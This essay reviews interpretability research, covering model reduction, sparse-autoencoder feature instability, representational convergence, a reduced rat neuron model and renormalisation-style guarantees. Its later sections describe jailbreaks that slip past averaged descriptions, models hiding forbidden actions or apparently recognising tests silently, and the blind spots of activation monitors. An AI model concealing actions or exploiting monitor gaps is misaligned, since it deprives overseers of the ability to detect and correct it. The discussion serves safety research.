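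y = tanh(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃)

At the edge of the model manifold, all three parameters go to infinity while their ratios stay fixed. The output then jumps from −1 to 1 at the line

x₁ = −(θ₂/θ₁)·x₂ − θ₃/θ₁

With parameters of 1, 2 and −4, the line is x₁ = 4 − 2x₂. The two remaining parameters are easy to interpret because they give the position of the boundary between the neuron's two answers. The reduced model leaves out how gradually the neuron switches between them. The paper predicts that networks of such neurons will reduce in a similar way, but doesn't reduce a trained one. Doing so would take a lot of computation, because the method recalculates the Fisher information matrix repeatedly for every parameter it removes.

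*From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) automates the last step, but for formulas that a computer search has fitted to data. The method tries setting a parameter to zero, taking it to a limit or making two parameters equal. It then refits the formula and keeps the change only if predictions on held-out data remain accurate enough. The resulting formulas were usually much shorter and often more accurate.

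Their results are also a reason not to look only at sloppy directions. Two coefficients of 3.01 and 2.99 might both strongly affect the output, yet a single shared coefficient of 3 could replace them. The closest method for neural networks that Guidetti and colleagues describe can only set parameters to zero, so it would miss this simplification.

Nobody appears to have taken a trained image classifier or language model, followed its sloppy directions to their limits and derived a smaller model whose parameters people can interpret. The nearest equivalent is the clock algorithm for modular addition, which describes a trained network with a few frequencies. Researchers found it by recognising waves in the network's weights and activity, without using the sloppy directions.

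## Sparse autoencoder features: are they stable units?

Researchers sometimes use parameter decomposition to look for units in a network's weights, but more often they look for them in its activity, using sparse autoencoders. These usually make the description of the network larger, whereas biologists use model reduction to make a model smaller. The larger description is worth having only if its features are better units than neurons. If they are, a researcher who repeats the work should find the same features and be able to predict the network's behaviour from them.

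### A large dictionary used sparingly

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activity x of one layer of a larger network. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths, f. The function σ, often ReLU, sets most of them to zero. In the decoder, every feature has a direction in the layer's activity. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises the loss

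‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on active features, such as the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

For GPT-2 Small, whose layers represent each token with 768 numbers, Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. The largest has 128 times as many features as the layer has numbers, but it describes an average token with only 44 active features.

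Sparse autoencoders use an enlarged dictionary because of superposition. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by encoding them in overlapping patterns. Suppose a layer has two units but must represent three features. The features can have directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply each unit's activity by the matching component of the feature's direction, add up the products and replace a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active at strength 1, the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each appears at half its strength.

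Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also works better in larger layers, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is about 0.035.

If the hypothesis is right, each neuron contributes to many features, and merging neurons would mix the features further. Researchers therefore have to separate the features first.

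### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order, but they started from different random weights. The researchers then paired the features of one autoencoder one to one with those of the other so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. They did this once for the encoders and once for the decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

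The two runs shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the second run responded to something unrelated. The overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew.

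Two later studies used a more lenient test, which compares only the decoder directions and lets several features share the same match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three autoencoders for each of several values of k (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*).

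| Study | Model | Dictionary size | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in a second run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% in a second run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of the other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

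The last figure is low partly because four-fifths of the features were hardly ever active. Even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

The features that recur across runs also affect the model's predictions more than those that don't. In the GPT-2 study, about 10% of the features appeared in almost none of the other runs. Removing a group of these damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. More training did not eliminate them, and they still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

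Gerasimov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features recurred across runs, yet automatically generated descriptions of the features could score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, and recurrence is better evidence.

Features that point in similar directions may still behave differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model's activity, separately removed its partner from an autoencoder trained with a different seed, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled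 the partners. The test included every sampled pair that had a measurable effect, even those whose directions matched badly.

### No right size for the dictionary

In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded characters. Splitting would be a minor problem if it eventually stopped at a set of basic units.

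Leask and colleagues explain why a sparse autoencoder might not find the most basic units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for every combination and activate only "blue square". If the two original directions are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the combined feature needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the training penalty is λ times the total strength, it falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the combinations, even though colour and shape are the more basic units.

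The researchers tested for missing features by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some only duplicated what was already there, but others improved the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768 and captured information that was missing from the smaller one altogether. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure".

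To find out whether features in large dictionaries can be broken down into smaller ones, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each direction using an average of four features from a new dictionary of 2,304. For instance, the features that made up the direction for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the smaller features, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time.

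Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries miss features, large ones contain compound features, and no single size gives a complete list of basic units. The evidence for compound features is weaker than the evidence for missing ones, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

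*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* compares splitting to a change of resolution in physics, with dictionary size as a cutoff that the researcher imposes. Ideally, this cutoff would match the finest detail that the network has learned, but the GPT-2 dictionaries do not show where that is. Each doubling in size lowered the reconstruction error by 6% to 18%, and the improvement shrank without a sudden stop. The eigenvalues of the growth-factor model had no natural cutoff either.

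### Attempts to stabilise the dictionary

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain nested dictionaries of several sizes to avoid the need to choose one size. The first few features must reconstruct the activity by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. This keeps general features in the smallest group. It also reduces absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" doesn't activate on the word "lion" because a "lion" feature already covers it.

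In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka training substantially reduced both splitting and absorption, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says it doesn't fully resolve them. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka training.

Archetypal sparse autoencoders are designed to produce similar features across runs. They restrict every feature to a weighted average of representative data points, and their inventors reported very stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs agreed because they had all started with the same decoder. With different random starts, the archetypal dictionaries moved towards each other more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between the nearest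 features of two runs was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK, on a scale where 0 means identical directions.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of active features that recurred in Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 features in the version they examined most closely. The number of recurring features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a more suitable dictionary size.

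A third approach is to pool the features from many training runs, remove duplicates and keep the features that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and briefly retrained the resulting dictionary, which then reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. The drawback is that the method requires training many dictionaries first.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison, in *Beyond SAEs*. They argue that the encoder causes some of the instability because it estimates all the feature strengths in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and solves for the best strengths separately for each input. They compared it with six kinds of sparse autoencoder on two image models and two small language models. ConSDL's matched features had an average cosine of 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for the other methods but only 2% higher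 than the best of them. Its advantage was larger for agreement between feature strengths, which was 13% higher than with the best alternative.

On artificial data with known features, ConSDL recovered nearly all of them. Methods whose runs agreed with one another also tended to learn features closer to the true ones. This supports using agreement between runs as a test when the true features are unknown, provided the runs really do start differently.

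ConSDL learns much the same features when it is run with a new seed, but different ones when its dictionary is larger. When Choi and colleagues made the dictionary four times larger, one feature for golden retrievers was replaced by six, for things like fur, tails and muzzles. In two ordinary kinds of sparse autoencoder, the retriever feature stayed almost the same.

### Running the model on its features

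To test how much information the features keep, researchers replace a layer's activity with the reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. They compare the model's loss with its original loss and with its loss when they set the layer's activity to zero:

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − reconstruction loss)/(zeroed loss − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and replacing the layer's activity with zero scores 0. For GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues report scores from 0.915 with 768 features to 0.980 with 98,304. Even a small shortfall from 1 can matter, because zeroing a layer greatly increases the model's loss. If the original loss is 3 and the zeroed loss is 10, a score of 0.980 means a loss of 3.14, which raises perplexity from 20 to 23. A score of 0.915 means a loss of about 3.6 and a perplexity of 36. The same two dictionaries score lower, at 0.876 and 0.970, when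 the baseline replaces the activity with its average instead of zero.

A good score also doesn't show that the features are closed. If depth takes the place of time, closure means that the features in one layer are enough to predict the features in later layers. The test doesn't measure this, because it replaces one layer and the original network computes everything after it. CLUE, the lumping algorithm for biochemical models, adds variables until it reaches closure. The usual loss for a sparse autoencoder only rewards reconstructing the current layer with few features, whether or not they keep the information the next layer uses. Some researchers instead train the features to preserve the model's final output.

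The activity that features fail to reconstruct is a particular problem for circuit tracing, which follows the influence of features from one layer to the next. Researchers usually add this reconstruction error back in as a separate term. The trace can then match the model's output on the input being studied, but any influence that passes through the error term remains unexplained. A trace that relies heavily on these terms is accurate, but it is not a closed description in terms of features.

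Reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, those trained on 25 and 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but in one common design they shared only 17% and 29% of their features with it, respectively. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but only 2% of features were shared with the reference.

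### Do different networks represent inputs alike?

The instability of features seems to conflict with evidence that networks represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture or training data, or if one learns from images and another from text. This Platonic representation hypothesis is close to the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't require the shared representation to consist of human concepts.

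According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether models place the same data points close together. One way is to find the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph in each model and count how many appear on both lists. For a language model, captions can replace the photographs. Agreement increased as models became more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded, and used the similarity that remained as a baseline. After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data lost most of their apparent convergence. Models were still similar in which inputs were neighbours, even across images and text,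 but not in the distances between those inputs. Two models might both place wolves near dogs, but at different distances. The researchers propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Others have questioned the strength of even the original evidence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank kinds of agreement from weak to strong. Under the Platonic hypothesis, the agreement is of the strongest kind, but the evidence for it is overlapping neighbours, which is close to the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that some of the similarity may come from chance correlations.

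Shared architecture could also explain part of the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights were more alike (0.864 on a standard similarity measure) than trained models (0.612). This is one of the measures whose trends largely disappeared after calibration, so the exact numbers may not mean much. Even so, a high score is evidence of shared learning only if untrained models score lower.

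Only the similarity between networks' neighbourhoods holds up under these tests. This is evidence for convergence, but much weaker evidence than finding the same variables in every network, which natural latents would require.

### Shared spaces without shared features

The overall similarity of two networks does not determine which features to choose, because it depends on how inputs relate to one another and not on their coordinates. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a lorry as (0, 1). Another has the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees, so its cat is at (0.71, 0.71), its dog at (0.14, 0.99) and its lorry at (−0.71, 0.71). Every number is different, but all the angles and distances are the same, so most similarity measures would give the two networks a perfect score.

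Differences of this kind can often be undone. In his thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) uses inputs that two networks have in common to translate between their coordinates. He reports that brain scans of different people viewing the same material can be aligned too.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer describe the same representation in the same coordinates, yet most of their features can differ. Rotation therefore can't fully explain the ambiguity, and some of it must come from how the autoencoders divide up the space.

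Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this ambiguity with artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Sparse autoencoders found the first 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane about equally well, and each run produced a different set.

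Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run span roughly the same subspace (a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions) as those from another. But by the researchers' measure, this subspace has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, and even an arbitrary subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random direction. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

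In Pythia-70M, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur across runs, which complicates the explanation. Lim and colleagues had expected these features to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. Chance matches are easier to find in a crowded region, but they don't fully explain the result, because matched features were usually active on the same tokens. The researchers suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run has to represent in detail.

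If shared subspaces explain much of the instability, researchers may find more agreement by comparing groups of related features than by comparing individual features. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar feature spaces even in different language models. Researchers would still have to choose directions within each space before naming anything in it, just as biochemists have to choose readable variables after an exact lumping.

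## A cortical neuron reduced to three features for one kind of stimulus

A sparse autoencoder has to describe a layer's activity on any text the model might read. Neuroscientists chose the narrower task of predicting whether one type of neuron in a rat fires when something moves one of the rat's whiskers. For this kind of stimulus, they reduced a model with thousands of inputs to three features.

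### From thousands of synapses to three features

A neuron in the cerebral cortex receives signals from thousands of other neurons through contacts called synapses. Excitatory synapses make the neuron more likely to fire a spike, a brief electrical pulse, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. The synapses lie along branches called dendrites, which can produce pulses of their own. The effect of a signal may therefore depend on where it arrives and which other signals arrive around the same time.

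Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, started from a detailed simulation, because recording every input to a living neuron is not yet practical. They built seven model neurons from the branching shapes of five real ones, with different densities of ion channels. They then placed each neuron at 81 positions in a model of the surrounding brain region, whose activity they based on recordings from anaesthetised rats. The reduction had five steps:

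1. Simulate 1,000 trials for each position and each of nine whiskers, which gives 729,000 trials per neuron.
2. Sort the synapses active in the previous 80 milliseconds into groups by type (excitatory or inhibitory), time (to the nearest millisecond) and distance from the cell body (in steps of 50 micrometres).
3. Pick one millisecond after the whisker moves. Find the weights that best separate the trials with a spike at that moment from those without, leaving out trials in which the neuron had already fired in the last 50 milliseconds.
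4. Convert the weighted total into a probability by counting how often the detailed neuron fired at each level.
5. Examine the errors. Most of them occurred just after an earlier spike, when the neuron is harder to excite, so subtract a penalty that depends on the time since that spike.

The weighted total at time t is

W(t) = Σ n_E(d, s)·a_E(d)·b_E(s) + Σ n_I(d, s)·a_I(d)·b_I(s)

where n_E(d, s) is the number of excitatory synapses at distance d that were active s milliseconds earlier, and n_I(d, s) is the same for inhibitory ones. The functions a and b give the weights for distance and time. For example, suppose 30 excitatory synapses have a combined weight of 1 each, 20 more distant ones have 0.5, and 15 inhibitory ones have −1. The total is 30 + 10 − 15 = 25. If the neuron has just fired and the penalty is 10, this falls to 15.

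Excitatory inputs had the most effect about 4 milliseconds before a spike, and inhibitory inputs about 9 milliseconds before. Inputs more than about 500 micrometres from the cell body had almost no effect. The three features are where the inputs arrive, when they arrive, and how recently the neuron fired.

These features are curves fitted to data, so the reduced model has many more than three parameters. Bast and colleagues tested whether simpler curves would work as well. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with a spike a higher value than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the first neuron, the weighted total scored 0.949 alone and 0.990 with the penalty. Giving equal weight to every input within 500 micrometres lowered the score to 0.955, and doing the same for every input in the last 50 milliseconds lowered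 it to 0.959. Including the type of cell that sent each signal did not help.

### What the 97% measures

The reduction is best known for its 97% accuracy, the share of trials in which the reduced and detailed models agree on whether the neuron fires at all in the 25 milliseconds after the whisker moves. The exact figure is 96.7%, for the first neuron, which had the highest accuracy of the seven. The average was 90.9%, and the lowest was 85.0%.

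High accuracy can be easy to achieve if a neuron rarely fires. If it stayed silent in 85% of trials, a model that never predicted a spike would be right 85% of the time, but its AUROC would be only 0.5. The seven reduced models must have captured much more than the neuron's usual silence, because their median AUROC was 0.97 at the peak of the response and they reproduced how the chance of a response varied with the whisker, the neuron and its position, with a correlation of 0.97.

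Accuracy can also understate how good the reduced model is, because the model draws its spikes at random from the probabilities it calculates. If it correctly calculates a 90% chance of a spike, it will still produce no spike in about a tenth of such trials.

These figures all compare one model with another. The comparison with real rats is looser. Across the nine whiskers, the reduced models' average responses correlated at 0.77 with those of recorded neurons, about the same as for the detailed models (0.76). The reduction kept most of the detailed models' realism but could not correct their errors.

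### Mechanisms hidden in the weights

The reduced model has no equations for the dendrites' own pulses, although these pulses occurred in the simulations. In one neuron, calcium pulses appeared in 18% of trials. The reduced model was right in 86% of those trials and 90% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

NMDA receptors, which amplify some excitatory signals, had a clearer effect. When Bast and colleagues removed them from the detailed model, the neuron responded less often, and the best weights covered a shorter distance and time. The reduced model then became almost perfect, with a top AUROC of 0.99999. With the receptors present, its ordinary weights had therefore captured part of their effect, and the rest had caused errors.

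A mechanism can thus disappear from the equations and still affect their parameters. In the reduced growth-factor model, a formula connected each new parameter to the original ones, so a biologist could calculate a drug's effect. The weights in the reduced neuron model come from fitting, so predicting the effect of a drug that blocks NMDA receptors would require going back to the detailed model.

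The reduced models can still predict the effects of some interventions. Bast and colleagues used them to separate the contributions of different groups of cells. The thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers, contributed strongly only when the neuron's main whisker moved, while a group of cells deep in the cortex contributed for all the whiskers. Removing the deep cells' response to the whisker made the neurons respond less, especially to neighbouring whiskers. The team had previously found the same effect in living rats.

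A later paper from this line of work, *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, says that the reduced models "reached consensus" on the three features. The curves did look alike across neurons with different shapes and ion channels, which is some evidence of convergence. But Bast and colleagues chose the features while studying the first neuron and then fitted the same kind of model to the other six, so the shared list of features is partly a result of the method.

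The reduced models also can't predict bursts, in which a neuron fires several spikes in quick succession. This matters little under anaesthesia, where even a calcium pulse led to a burst in only 4% of cases, but bursts are more common in awake rats. Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need their own reductions, possibly with more features. They contrast their approach with an earlier one that aimed to cover a wide range of inputs and needed a seven-layer neural network to imitate a single neuron.

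### One condition at a time

One of the neuroscientists later proposed studying language models in the same way. Researchers would pick a condition that matters for safety, such as situations in which deceiving the user would help the model achieve a goal. They would then search for the smallest set of features that predicts the model's behaviour there, rather than trying to understand everything it does. Other conditions could have different reduced models.

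The person who made the proposal was confident about the neuroscience but had not tested the method on a language model, and warned that some behaviours might have no simple description. One advantage of working with an artificial network is that researchers can record every activation, whereas the neuroscientists needed a simulation to get a neuron's inputs.

The search itself would be harder to transfer to language models. The neuroscientists could group thousands of synapses naturally by distance and time before they fitted any weights. The units within a model's layer have no comparable arrangement, so researchers would first have to find a good way to group them.

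Defining the condition is also difficult. An experimenter knows when a whisker moves, but nobody has a complete list of situations in which deception would help a language model. Researchers would have to construct examples, and a model that recognised them as tests might behave differently in real use. As the growth-factor model showed, a description that works in familiar experiments can fail in new ones.

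### The input that the average misses

A reduced model can be accurate on average and still miss the rare input that matters most. A commenter raised this objection to an essay that called for a more physics-like approach to interpretability, one that looks for general laws of whole networks instead of cataloguing their features and circuits. The commenter's example was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. If a one-sentence rhyme can do this, a single number averaged over millions of parameters will not reveal it. The commenter expected alignment failures to be narrow exploits like this more often than gradual changes in some overall quantity.

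The essay's author replied that the contrast with physics was mostly an analogy. A "second law of thermodynamics" for language models would give researchers general guidance, as the law against perpetual motion does for engineers, and work on features and circuits would still be useful. This is a sensible reason to do both kinds of research, but it doesn't explain how a researcher would detect the rhyme using a physics-like description.

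The objection also applies to reductions that don't average over parameters, because researchers usually average the errors over inputs. If one prompt in 100,000 is a successful jailbreak, a reduced model can miss every jailbreak and still be 99.999% accurate. Its accuracy would fall if jailbreaks became more common, which can happen once someone finds a prompt that works and other people copy it.

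In the rat neuron, bursts are the closest equivalent to jailbreaks. The reduction could leave them out because they had little effect on accuracy in the condition that Bast and colleagues studied, but they would matter much more in an awake animal. Building a reduction of a language model specifically for jailbreaks would help with the kinds that researchers already know about. To cover unknown kinds, they would need a limit on how much the discarded details can ever affect the model's behavior.

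### Renormalisation with a row of magnets

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a research agenda that Lauren Greenspan and others published in February 2026, aims to provide such a limit. It was inspired by renormalisation, a method from physics. Each step of renormalisation removes some of a system's fine detail and adjusts the remaining quantities to account for the loss.

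A long row of small magnets gives a simple example. Each magnet points up or down, and each pair of neighbours agrees 95% of the time. The correlation between neighbours is the chance that they agree minus the chance that they disagree, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

If we now remove every second magnet, the remaining neighbours are magnets that used to be two links apart. They agree if both links agreed or both disagreed, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so their correlation is 0.9² = 0.81. The shorter row therefore follows the same kind of model with a lower correlation. Repeating the step four more times gives correlations of 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, by which point the remaining magnets are almost independent.

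By contrast, a weak magnetic field that pushes every magnet upwards gets stronger as we remove magnets. Each removed magnet's share of the push passes to its neighbours, so the first step nearly doubles the push on each magnet that remains. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows as the description gets coarser, and irrelevant if it shrinks. We can ignore the irrelevant quantities when predicting the row's large-scale behaviour.

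The method doesn't always produce a simpler model. According to the agenda, removing magnets from a two-dimensional grid gives an exact description in which distant magnets affect one another directly. Deleting these long-range links makes the description inexact.

### A limit on what the discarded details can do

For a neural network, a researcher would have to supply a set of features, an order from coarse to fine, a cutoff, and an output to preserve within a stated error. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that output, and a limit on how much everything below the cutoff can affect it. The agenda calls the property that makes this possible "separation of scales." In its ideal form, given the coarse description, changing the discarded details can alter the chosen output by at most a stated amount, ε.

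The output might be the probability that a language model complies with a harmful request. Suppose a researcher discards 10,000 directions in the network's activity, each of which can raise or lower some score for compliance by up to 0.001. If the directions push up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000). If they all push the same way, the total is 10. The discarded directions would seem to matter little in tests on ordinary prompts, but a carefully chosen prompt might make their effect a hundred times larger.

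The agenda describes a strict limit on all the discarded components as the ideal and a weaker, probabilistic limit as a reasonable goal. In this example, a probabilistic limit could hold and still allow the rare prompt, so meeting the commenter's objection requires the strict limit. Even a strict limit would cover only changes confined to the discarded part. A jailbreak could still work through the features the researcher kept, although the researcher would then have some chance of noticing it.

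Most of this programme is still a plan. Physicists have proved separation of scales for many idealised systems and supported it with measurements in others. The agenda contains a conjecture that training gives a neural network its own hierarchy of features with a finest level of detail, but no claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. It cites gaps in some networks' eigenvalues as a sign of this hierarchy. Interpretability tools with guaranteed limits don't exist yet, and according to the agenda, the first rigorous ones are expected to work only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

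Theory is most developed for networks with extremely wide layers. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on the same programme, explains that at infinite width the parameters hardly move from their starting values, so the network can't learn new features. Physicists can add corrections for finite width. In experiments on handwritten digits, a renormalised description made much better predictions than the uncorrected limit. However, the essay says these results are unlikely to extend far beyond such simple images, because a method that uses only correlations can also learn to recognise the digits.

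Someone commenting on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether these methods, given only the chemistry at every point in a tiger's body, would find structure such as its different tissues or only its average properties. The reply gave the example of semiconductors, in which physicists can treat the regular crystal as a smooth background, describe the nearest impurities individually and average over the rest. The hope is to explain a particular behaviour of a network in a similar way, with a few specific circuits and an averaged background. This answers the jailbreak objection better than the earlier reply did, because the description could include an unusual circuit. But researchers would have to know which circuits to keep, and nobody has yet done this for a language model.

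The same reply suggests a more immediate step, treating whatever an interpretation fails to explain as normally distributed noise. This would be better than ignoring it, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker. In the example with 10,000 directions, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a total of 10 would seem practically impossible.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

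Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes such a change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team's main aim used to be to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

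This is partly because a model's written reasoning may become less reliable for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also has to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted.

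The change resembles a biologist choosing a quantity of interest before reducing a model. A tool for detecting hidden misbehaviour can ignore most of what a network does. The team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise at different levels of abstraction.

One of Anthropic's newer tools translates activations into text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers have learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and similar tools, but the results are still complex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the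 description has to preserve information about the activation.

This training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. The cases show why a reduced model based on artificial tests of deception might not apply to real use.

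These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they only describe the network's state at one point. They don't provide rules for predicting what it will do next, so they are not a reduced model of the network. Training rewards reconstructing the whole activation, so a description could leave out a small detail that matters for safety.

Lindsey argues that concern about unwritten reasoning has made it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such monitors would also face the problem of rare events. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.990, the same as the reduced model of the first rat neuron, might catch 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 500 would be correct, so the monitor would be useful mainly for choosing which conversations to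 check more carefully.
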